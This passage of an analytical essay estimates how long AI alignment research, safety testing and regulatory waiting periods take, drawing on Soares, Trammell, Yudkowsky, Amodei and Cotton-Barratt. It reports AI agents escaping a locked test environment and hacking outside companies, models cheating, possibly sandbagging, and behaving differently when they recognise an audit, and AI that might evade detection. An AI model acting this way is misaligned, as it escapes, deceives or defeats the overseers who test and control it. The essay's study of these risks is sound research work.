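Some advances may take even longer. Soares reads the history of mathematics and physics as showing that a field often builds on a framing that is subtly wrong. Its students learn the technical tools but are less attached to the framing, and eventually some of them find a better one. Soares cites Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. If alignment has to go through three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many people join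 the field, and Soares thinks even 25 years would be fast.

Soares has also argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time. Able newcomers tend to start their own research programmes. In Soares's view, Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes contribute little to each other, and a third researcher with a new vision would not speed up either of them. Support staff and a few like-minded colleagues might make one such researcher twice as fast. Soares reports trying several ways to get research leaders to combine their efforts, none of which worked.

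In a second toy model, every research leader has an approach that would succeed after 30 years of study. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first leader starts, no matter how many others join.

### Whether many attempts can replace a long one

Readers of Soares's arguments objected to the fixed 30 years. Suppose instead that the time an approach takes is random and averages 30 years, and that a researcher who has not yet succeeded always has the same chance of succeeding in the next year. If n people work independently, the first success then comes after an average of 30/n years. Ten people would need three years on average, as fast as if they had divided one project perfectly among themselves.

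This result depends on the strong assumption that each researcher has about a 3% chance of solving the problem in the first year, and that one who has studied it for 20 years has no better chance in the next year than a beginner. That might describe a search for a lucky idea, but not work in which each concept builds on the last.

Another reader pointed out that an approach may have a minimum length as well as an element of luck. If every approach needs 25 years plus a random wait that averages five, the first success comes after 25 + 5/n years on average. The three assumptions agree for a single researcher and then diverge:

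| Research leaders | Always 30 years | 25 years plus a random wait averaging 5 | Random wait averaging 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 30 years | 25.5 years | 3 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 25.05 years | 0.3 years |

The useful evidence would therefore be how long the fastest successful attempts at deep theoretical problems took, especially when many people were trying. Knowing the average length of past projects would not settle the dispute.

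Extra researchers may be worth having even if they save no time. Several readers thought that most directions in alignment lead nowhere and that nobody can tell which until someone explores them. If each direction has a 1% chance of working, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Soares partly agrees, and describes the spread of researchers across many directions as healthy. Failed attempts also help newcomers, who can read why an approach failed instead of spending years on it.

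Critics also questioned the historical examples. One noted that Einstein and Grothendieck gained a great deal from working with mathematicians. Another observed that Soares's cases come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering has often moved much faster when governments put more people on it, as in wartime. A defender of Soares replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that many engineers can build on a framework in parallel only after someone has found one that works.

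The disagreement is partly about which alignment problem people mean. The engineering description already fits well for failures that a benchmark can measure, as Anthropic showed on small models in its August study. It fits much less well for systems whose work people can't judge, where researchers are still repairing the definitions their theorems rely on.

Soares's conclusion about capabilities research depends on the premise that a project shortens the wait for AGI, as the two-year loss in the toy model assumes. Building AGI, like alignment, may involve both serial and divisible work. If so, a project brings AGI closer only when it speeds up the serial steps, and an alignment researcher who helps with the divisible ones may not bring it closer. Giving priority to serial work is also difficult in practice, because it requires knowing which work is serial, and people may learn that only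 by doing the parallel research.

Other readers argued that researchers should, as a matter of strategy, plan for the case in which Soares is wrong, because if alignment takes decades of conceptual work, it will probably come too late anyway. This may be sensible advice, but it is not a reason to expect the work to go faster.

A more substantial reply is that people may not have to do all the serial work themselves. They might only need practical methods good enough to align an AI system of roughly human ability, which could then help align a more capable one. The time required would depend on how fast AI systems can do research.

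### More researchers or faster ones

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific progress:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and S is how many times faster that share becomes. If 40% of the work goes 90 times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.65 times as fast. Even if that 40% took no time at all, the whole job would go only 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67, times as fast.

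The earlier hypothetical project has ten months of divisible work and eight months of sequential steps, so f is 10/18. Ten times the staff would double its speed, and unlimited staff would make it at most 2.25 times as fast. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic because the bottlenecks may change as AI improves.

AI can raise f by adding copies of a researcher or by making each copy think faster. Extra copies shorten only the work that people can divide. Faster thinking also shortens sequential work, as long as that work consists of thinking. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress*, an interview study, asked AI researchers to imagine a company with 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. This multiplies the company's research labour by 900. The company could get the same amount of labour from 900 copies that think at normal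 speed, but in Soares's model they would not shorten the sequential work.

With 900 copies of everyone, each of the four long parts still takes 25 years. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast gets through 25 years of thought in ten months, provided that no step has to wait for an experiment. Waiting quickly reduces the advantage, as these figures show for experiments that take as long as before:

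| Share of the 25 years spent waiting for experiments | 900 copies at normal speed | Thinking 30 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 years | 10 months |
| 10% | 25 years | 3 years 3 months |
| 20% | 25 years | 5 years 8 months |
| 50% | 25 years | 12 years 11 months |

If even a tenth of the original time was spent waiting, the fast researcher takes almost four times as long as with no waiting. This includes waiting for people. If human experts have to read and accept each result before the next step can begin, their reading takes as long as it did before.

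This is fairly hopeful for the kind of work that worries Soares most. Pure theory may need few experiments, so it could gain more from fast thinking than research that depends on long training runs would. But the AI system would have to be good at conceptual work, and people would have to recognise when it was wrong. The evidence on both is weak so far. When Claude Fable 5 picked the better of two safety research proposals, it agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time.

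The effect on Soares's generational argument is less clear. A developer might train a new AI system much faster than a university can educate a new generation, and it would have no career invested in the old ideas. But copies of one system tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though training could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

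AI can also save time by choosing better experiments. A researcher who needs five rounds of testing instead of ten waits half as long, even if each round takes the same time as before. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this skill, which AI forecasters call research taste. It estimates that taste doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with about every eight points under an earlier set of assumptions. With the new estimate, a forecasting model called the AI Futures Model finds that better taste alone makes each doubling of AI research speed come sooner than the last in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. The result depends on assumptions about aspects of taste that the study did not measure.

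### Trammell's ceiling on useful research

Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival. If two research teams make the same discovery, the second copy is worth almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

Economists' usual growth models allow for some of this, since doubling the number of researchers may much less than double the speed of progress. But the speed has no ceiling in these models, so enough researchers could produce any speed. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because someone has to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

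Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, which covers whatever lets researchers divide, carry out, coordinate and combine their work. The scarcer of two things limits effective research, which in symbols is

E = min(R, P)

E is effective research, R is the raw supply of researchers and equipment, and P is the largest supply that people can put to use with current parallelization technology. If a laboratory can run 10,000 AI researchers but can usefully coordinate only 2,000, E is 2,000. Another 90,000 agents would not increase E, but better coordination software would. Trammell cites Anthropic's development of agent teams as an example of such software.

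Unlike Soares's 25 years, this ceiling can rise. In the robot factory, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once instead of one after another. But building the simulator is itself a research project, with its own limits on how many people can help.

What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast P rises. In the simplest model of an intelligence explosion, better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose it rises each year by an amount proportional to E. Its percentage growth rate is then proportional to E/A, so the rate rises only if E grows faster than A.

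A hypothetical example illustrates the three cases Trammell describes. Technology starts out growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, so it doubles about every eight months. R rises as A to the power 1.5, and P and R start out equal.

| Case | How P rises | First thousandfold advance | Next thousandfold advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P keeps up with R | A to the power 1.5 | 1.9 years | 22 days |
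| P rises faster than A but slower than R | A to the power 1.2 | 3.7 years | 11 months |
| P rises only as fast as A | A | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |

In the top row, growth explodes as the usual model predicts. In the middle row, it still explodes, but more slowly. In the bottom row, growth never accelerates, although automation may already have raised it to a higher steady rate. Trammell doesn't claim to know which row describes the real world.

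Forecasters often compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort behind them has grown. If algorithms improved faster, the usual model predicts an explosion once AI does the research. Trammell argues that this no longer follows if a ceiling exists. He believes a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so data from those periods provide little evidence about how P behaves when researchers become abundant.

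Trammell identifies two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. One is that some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More computers let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten a single experiment.

Training a large model, for example, involves two such chains, according to *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024). The model learns from one batch of data before it moves on to the next, and within each batch, each layer runs only after the layer before it. The paper estimates that, with the chips and methods of 2024, a "latency wall" makes training runs above 10³¹ operations infeasible. It suggests that larger batches and wider models with fewer layers could raise this limit, but that they may be difficult to achieve.

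A laboratory also cannot avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that storing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion parameters, even at one bit per parameter, would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Even nine agents can have trouble with this. When Anthropic ran a team without separate starting suggestions, the agents settled on a few similar ideas. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and read each other's code and experiment logs without years of education. That could raise P a great deal in one jump, but there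 would still be a ceiling. If AI systems later learned to share memories directly, coordination might become a minor problem, and the length of experiments would matter more.

Trammell's model doesn't separate alignment research from capabilities research, and the difference could be important. Capabilities research can often be scored automatically, which makes it easy to spread across thousands of agents. If alignment research has a lower limit on what it can gain from parallel work, it could fall behind even when a developer gives it half of the agents. But faster thinking could help alignment more than capabilities if capabilities progress depends on long training runs while alignment theory depends mostly on thought.

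### Where AI-assisted research slows down now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code to run finished models.

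An agent that watches a training run saves a researcher's attention and may catch a fault early, but it doesn't make a healthy run finish sooner. If agents took over 46% of a researcher's working time and did that work instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of 1.85. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks of a certain length, not a share of all research time, so the true limit could be quite different.

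*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. In the model, AI's effect on progress in any field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. A high score on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how fast the whole field will progress.

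If AI speeds up only some stages of research, unfinished work is likely to collect at the slower ones. Suppose agents propose 100 ideas a week where people used to propose ten, but a laboratory can still test only ten. The backlog grows by 90 a week. The laboratory gets no more results than before, although it may get better ones if the agents can pick out the most promising ideas.

### An experiment nobody has run

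Nobody has measured what share of alignment research is serial. Soares's 10% is an invented number, and Trammell writes that even for research in general, hardly anyone has studied how well the work divides.

Trammell proposes an experiment in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how far each group got in a fixed period. NanoGPT is a small open-source language model that people already compete to train as fast as possible. At some group size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The researchers could then give the agents better coordination tools and see how much that size changed.

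Such an experiment has to distinguish whether progress slows because too many agents are working at once or because they have already found the easy improvements. It could compare ten agents working for ten weeks with 100 agents working for one week. Both groups put in 100 agent-weeks, so if the smaller group got further, the difference would show how much progress was lost by working in parallel.

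The AI company Prime Intellect has come close to the first half of this set-up. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, spent two weeks trying to reduce the number of training steps NanoGPT needs to reach a target. They carried out about 10,000 runs in about 14,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to around 42 GPUs running continuously. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

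That is an improvement of 2%. It could be small because the agents coordinated badly or because people had already found most of the possible gains. Prime Intellect did not vary the size of the group, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. It does suggest that a company with some idle computers could run the full experiment.

Trammell has also suggested studying the past improvements to NanoGPT. If each of them helps by itself, different people could have found them at the same time. If some help only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order.

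A similar test for alignment could reuse the ten failures from Anthropic's August study, with five, 50 and 500 agents working on each for 48 hours. Its results would apply only to failures that a program can score. A program can't score the conceptual work Soares has in mind, so evidence about it would have to come from the history of similar discoveries. One reader of Soares's argument proposed listing important discoveries and checking how people made each one, but was not sure how to choose the list fairly.

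## Extra development, testing and waiting time for each new model

Soares and Trammell consider how long discoveries take. Once researchers have found a method, a developer still needs calendar time to apply it to each new model and check the result. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, estimated that extra time by comparing two projects. One builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but keeping its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every shortcut and builds an unaligned superintelligence. Both have the same ideas about how to make AI capable, and similar computing power. Yudkowsky proposes that the careful project will normally need at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less.

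The two limits, 50% more time and two more years, are equal when the careless project takes four years, so the careful one takes at least six. If the careless project takes one year, the careful one takes at least 18 months. For careless projects longer than four years, the minimum extra time stays at two years, so a careful version of a ten-year project takes at least twelve.

Because the two projects start with the same ideas about how to build AGI, the careful one's delay has to come from work on the system itself, such as extra components, reviews and tests. A second careful team would have to repeat that work even if it had read everything the first team wrote.

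The formal statement does not fully separate research costs from per-project costs. It holds constant only ideas about capabilities, so the careful project may still have to find some alignment methods, and Yudkowsky expects that one of its important ideas could involve a deep unsolved problem. In a later restatement, both projects have "the same stock of ideas and methods", which fits a per-project cost better. Yudkowsky also had in mind one project that builds one system, whereas a developer that trains several models a year has to find the extra time for each of them.

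### Rockets, surgeons and language models

Yudkowsky's evidence comes mostly from ordinary engineering. A team checks a space probe with unusual care because nobody can correct it after launch. NASA has written almost bug-free software for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line, with several reviews and a chain of approvals for each part. Surgery on people probably takes at least 50% longer than equally complex surgery on large plants would take if killing 10% of the plants were acceptable.

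A careful AI project would lose time in similar ways. It would build tools to see what the AI is doing, and a second AI to inspect the first. It would reject fast designs that nobody could inspect, and it would make major decisions wait for a person. After a surprise, it would stop everything instead of trying patches until the program ran again.

These comparisons make some delay very plausible, but they are weak support for the figure of 50%. The NASA example concerns money, and a hundredfold cost per line need not mean a hundredfold delay, because reviewers can read different parts of a program at once. The surgical figure is Yudkowsky's guess. He also points out that people tend to underestimate how long their projects will take, but the careless project will run late too, so this is weak evidence about the ratio between the two projects' durations.

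Developers today can leave some checks until after a chatbot's release because they can still retrain, restrict or withdraw it then. They couldn't do this with the space probe in the analogies, and may not be able to with the superhuman system Yudkowsky had in mind.

Some of the predicted behaviour has appeared anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training.

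The training times available so far fall short of 50%. Post-training added about 19% to the base training time of the largest Olmo 3 Think model, and not all of that was alignment work. The repeat of InstructGPT's pipeline took up to three months, but no training time for GPT-3 itself is available for comparison.

### Testing before release

Testing times are much shorter than they were for GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times report, gives six months of testing for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a 2025 reasoning model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, also based on that report, adds that testers sometimes had less than a week.

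For later OpenAI models, miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects the periods that outside testers have published:

| Model | Outside tester | Length of testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The rows give a sense of scale but don't form a trend, because METR, a nonprofit, studies whether models could cause catastrophes by acting autonomously, while SecureBio studies biological risks. Six months of tests would meet Yudkowsky's 50% for any model that took up to a year to build, but three weeks would do so only for a model built in six weeks or less.

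METR had access to GPT-5 for the four weeks before its release and examined whether it had dangerous abilities, but did not assess its alignment. METR received its first version of the model on July 10 and had preliminary results three weeks later, on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7, which left six days to act on any bad results. That might be enough time to add a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again.

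A fuller assessment takes longer. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would carry out sabotage. It stopped collecting evidence on August 20, 2025, and finished the report on October 26, after 67 days of analysis, writing and reviews by an internal team and by METR. No decision about the model depended on the pilot, so nobody had a reason to hurry. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 only 69 days apart, and a report that slow would have taken up nearly the whole interval.

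Release dates can also be misleading about when the risk begins. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than the best model then on sale. Model 2 had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

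### What automated audits have shortened

AI has sped up testing most clearly in the reading of transcripts, which used to be slow. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI reviewer that read GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. A larger human team could also have sped up this work, because it can be split among many people.

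Whole audits have become fast too. In its search on the early Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 needed little more than an hour for each round of training and auditing, if it ran the rounds one at a time. For failures that developers already know how to provoke, the audit itself no longer has to delay a release.

But automation probably doesn't explain OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025. The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition and described the new tests as less thorough.

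The value of a fast audit also depends on whether the model behaves as it would outside a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator used tools that examine the model's internal state. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that influence a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model would have behaved otherwise, and running ten times as many audits would not answer that question.

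After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that a future model with far fewer signs of bad behaviour might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't settle the matter, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Some of the evidence METR values comes from monitoring a model while staff use it, which can take weeks.

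### Government access and the employees' letter

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the order and the government's interventions in particular releases together amount to one.

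Thirty days is close to the four weeks METR had with GPT-5. The framework may add no time if officials test a model at the same time as the company and its outside evaluators, but it adds as much as a month per model if officials start after the others have finished.

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures from workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by August 2. The signers include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

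As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter did not call for a slowdown yet. This matters for cost because developing ways to verify a slowdown would be a fixed research cost that many countries and companies could share, whereas using them would delay each new model.

### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a law for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. It would also let the government block dangerous training or releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

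Of the proposals, a waiting period has the most direct effect on calendar time. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer could not use that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent a chain in which each AI system builds its successor without human involvement or understanding.

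The wait restricts one internal use of the model but does not by itself delay the release. Meanwhile, the developer could test the model, sell access to it or use it for safety research. Government access and outside tests could take place during the same weeks, so the total time could be shorter than the sum of the separate periods.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to competitive pressure, since a firm that waits alone can fall behind. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Many of those fixes will also benefit later models, so part of this delay may not be needed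 again.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) treats the delay as less significant. A model by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, finds that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. Amodei is referring to Anthropic's competitive position, while Lifland is measuring how much time everyone gains before AI becomes dangerous, and other research at Anthropic continues during the six weeks.

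The same model gives larger effects for the waiting periods:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. The figures for the longer wait assume the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

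Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler estimate. If six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. That is several times Lifland's estimate, mainly because Häggström assumes that all progress stops during each wait. Häggström still considers 84 days hopelessly inadequate and wants Anthropic to stop. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement.

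### A 75-day wait at two and four generations a year

The share of the year that a wait takes up is

share = g·d / 365

where g is the number of model generations a year and d the length of the wait in days. At 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, a developer with two generations a year would spend 150 days unable to use its newest model for capabilities research. With four generations it would spend 300.

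| Length of wait | Two generations a year | Four generations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 28 days (8%) | 56 days (15%) |
| 60 days | 120 days (33%) | 240 days (66%) |
| 75 days | 150 days (41%) | 300 days (82%) |
| 90 days | 180 days (49%) | 360 days (99%) |

With two generations a year, the newest model could help with capabilities research for about three and a half months before its successor arrived. With four, it could help for 16 days.

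Anthropic's recent schedule is closer to the faster case. It launched *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) on June 9, the 5.1 versions on September 1 and the 5.2 versions on November 9, with gaps of 84 and 69 days. If Anthropic finished training at similar intervals, a 75-day wait for the first model would have ended nine days before the second finished training. The wait for the second would have ended six days after the third finished training. Anthropic's researchers would nearly always have been working with a model one generation old.

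That is much milder than losing 82% of the year. If all work stopped for 75 days after each model, a developer with four generations a year would drop to 2.2, and each would take 82% longer. That would exceed Yudkowsky's 50%, but for a developer with two generations a year, the increase would be only 41%. Under Amodei's rule, people keep working with help from the previous model, so the true delay depends on how much better the new one is at research. The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, but that figure covers AI help in general, not the advantage of one generation over the last.

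How often the wait applies also depends on what counts as "significantly greater" capabilities. If the 5.1 and 5.2 upgrades were too small to qualify, the wait would have applied once between June and November instead of three times. A developer could split a large improvement into several small ones to stay below the threshold.

A longer wait helps alignment by allowing time for tests that can't be sped up. If each test takes three days, an evaluator could run 25 in sequence during a 75-day wait, but only four during a 14-day wait.

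### Whether small developers could pay

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms would use regulation to keep out competitors. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his argument that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single model family. Sacks argues that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

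Sacks's "fixed costs" are per-model overhead that is the same for small models as for large ones. Suppose an assessment and an outside audit cost $1 million per model. A large laboratory with four models would pay $4 million, while a company that adapts 200 small models for its clients would pay $200 million. This would be a serious objection to the law if it covered every model.

Amodei's outline is for frontier models, though, and the waiting period would hardly affect a company that adapts a small model to process invoices, because it isn't using that model to build a more capable one. The objection therefore applies mainly to assessments and audits, and its strength depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. A high threshold protects small firms but also exempts smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about these too, because people can download and customise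 them until few safeguards remain.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks proposed in September relying on product liability instead of government approval. Amodei wants both and rejects relying on liability alone, in a passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability adds no compulsory wait to any model, but a court awards damages only after the harm, and a company can't pay in full for a catastrophe if the damages exceed its assets.

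## Cotton-Barratt's curves: which cost dominates as systems become superhuman

Amodei's waiting period would be about the same length for every frontier model it covered, but the amount of alignment work a model needs may change a great deal as models become more capable. Cotton-Barratt (2024) represents that change as a curve in *Safety tax functions*.

The curve reconciles two common ways of talking about AI safety: "solving the alignment problem", which implies that spending on it can eventually stop, and paying a "safety tax", which implies that a share of resources will go to safety forever.

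Cotton-Barratt considers any technology that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. For each level of capability C, some level of safety S would avert the danger. With a "once-and-done" problem, S rises with C until someone finds a solution and then stays flat. Fire-resistant materials, for example, protect buildings much larger than the ones their inventors had in mind. With an ongoing problem, S keeps rising as C increases. In computer security, for example, each advance in the underlying infrastructure gives attackers new ways in. Many problems combine the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of unreliable signals, but they make every message slightly less efficient to send.

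Cotton-Barratt measures C and S by the total investment in each so far, in dollars or researcher-months, so the tax is S/C. The tax falls whenever the safety requirement grows more slowly, in percentage terms, than investment in capability, so an ongoing safety problem doesn't necessarily mean a rising tax. For example, if capability spending rises tenfold and the safety requirement rises fivefold, the tax halves.

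The peak of the curve is the highest tax the technology requires. The long-run level is the tax once the technology is mature and nothing general is left to discover about making it more capable or safer. By then, developers pay only to apply known methods. Earlier, they also pay to find those methods, so the tax is probably higher. A technology with little power needs almost no safety work, so the curve starts low and should peak somewhere in the middle. *Safety tax functions* allows for several peaks, or for none above the long-run level if safety research finishes early enough.

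Cotton-Barratt guesses that the tax's peak height matters most for whether people can coordinate to pay it, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and the tax's long-run level. A tax that never exceeded 0.1% would be fairly easy to pay. One that reached 1,000 times the spending on capability would require very serious coordination.

### Why the peak may come just above human level

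In a second post, *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt argues that the peak for AI probably comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning clearly better than people but not overwhelmingly so.

The argument starts with systems about as good as humans at research and strategic planning. Such systems have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would find it hard to build their own power base or to set up a secret AI laboratory, which would need a lot of computing power and a large organisation. They might try to steer an existing laboratory from inside, but developers can look for that and have far more physical power.

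Cotton-Barratt expects strongly superintelligent systems to need a lower tax. Some way surely exists to build a mind that does a lot of useful and safe thinking, even if the first designs need heavy oversight. By then, moderately superintelligent systems will probably have worked out much of the general theory, and developers will have had plenty of practice with systems that were already dangerous, though a new kind of AI might make some of that practice obsolete.

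In between, the systems are dangerous and the research is unfinished. Automation is also most likely to be uneven during this period. Earlier, people automate each field at human speed, so no field gets very far ahead. Later, AI can probably do every kind of research well. In the middle, AI may be superhuman at capabilities research but still poor at safety research, which has fewer good metrics and may require philosophical judgement about which directions are safe.

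Suppose safety requires one unit of work for every ten units of capabilities work, a tax of 10%. If AI makes each dollar of capabilities research 20 times as productive and each dollar of safety research only five times as productive, the required tax rises to 40%. If the two multipliers are reversed, it falls to 2.5%.

So far, the claim about uneven automation has the best support. Anthropic's agents quickly found fixes for failures that a benchmark could score, but Claude Fable 5 was not much better than chance at choosing between two safety research proposals. The claim about early AGI relies partly on developers keeping control of their systems. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked outside companies. Nothing close to an existential catastrophe followed, as Cotton-Barratt would expect, but the escape makes developers' control look less secure.

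The expected fall in the tax at strong superintelligence is harder to test. It depends on moderately superintelligent systems doing much of the safety research and on people being able to trust the results. A developer that doesn't do the safety work needed at the peak therefore has little reason to expect the fall. Cotton-Barratt doesn't claim great confidence in this picture and asks others where they think the peak lies.

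### Separating research from overhead

In a footnote to the first post, Cotton-Barratt admits that the curves merge upfront research with the marginal cost of implementation, and accepts this because the two are probably linked in practice. They behave very differently as spending grows, though. Separated, they give

tax = F/C + v

F is the fixed research cost, C is total spending on capability, and v is the overhead of applying the method, as a share of C. In the earlier formula for a developer's bill, v was a dollar amount per model.

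Suppose F is $10 billion and v is 3%. When C is $50 billion, research adds 20 percentage points and the tax is 23%. When C is $500 billion, research adds 2 percentage points and the tax is 5%.

With a constant F, this formula gives a tax that only falls. A peak appears if the research requirement starts small and grows as more capable systems reveal new problems. These invented figures produce one:

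| Spending on capability | Research needed so far | Research share (F/C) | Tax, with v at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% | 4% |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | 10% | 13% |
| $50 billion | $10 billion | 20% | 23% |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | 2% | 5% |
| $5 trillion | $10 billion | 0.2% | 3.2% |

Research makes up 87% of the tax at the peak and about 6% in the last row. Fixed research can therefore dominate during the most dangerous period even if overhead dominates in the long run.

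Because the tax is a ratio of running totals, it can hide a sudden rise in the safety spending required. Between $10 billion and $50 billion of capability spending, the developer in the table has to spend another $10.2 billion on safety, or about 26 cents for each new dollar of capability spending. If the extra $9 billion of research became necessary only between $45 billion and $50 billion, the developer would have to spend $1.83 on safety for each new dollar of capability spending over that range, but the tax would still peak at 23%.

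The tax also falls less, or not at all, if researchers have to find a new method for each generation of models:

| When the developer pays for research | Tax at $50 billion | Tax at $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, once | 23% | 5% |
| $10 billion again for a second generation that costs $450 billion | 23% | 7% |
| $10 billion for each of ten generations that cost $50 billion each | 23% | 23% |
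| $200 billion more for a second generation that costs $450 billion | 23% | 45% |

Paying for research again adds little to the alignment tax if capability spending has grown much faster than the cost of the research. The tax stays high if spending per generation is flat, and it rises if each new problem is much harder than the last.

### Leike's two scenarios

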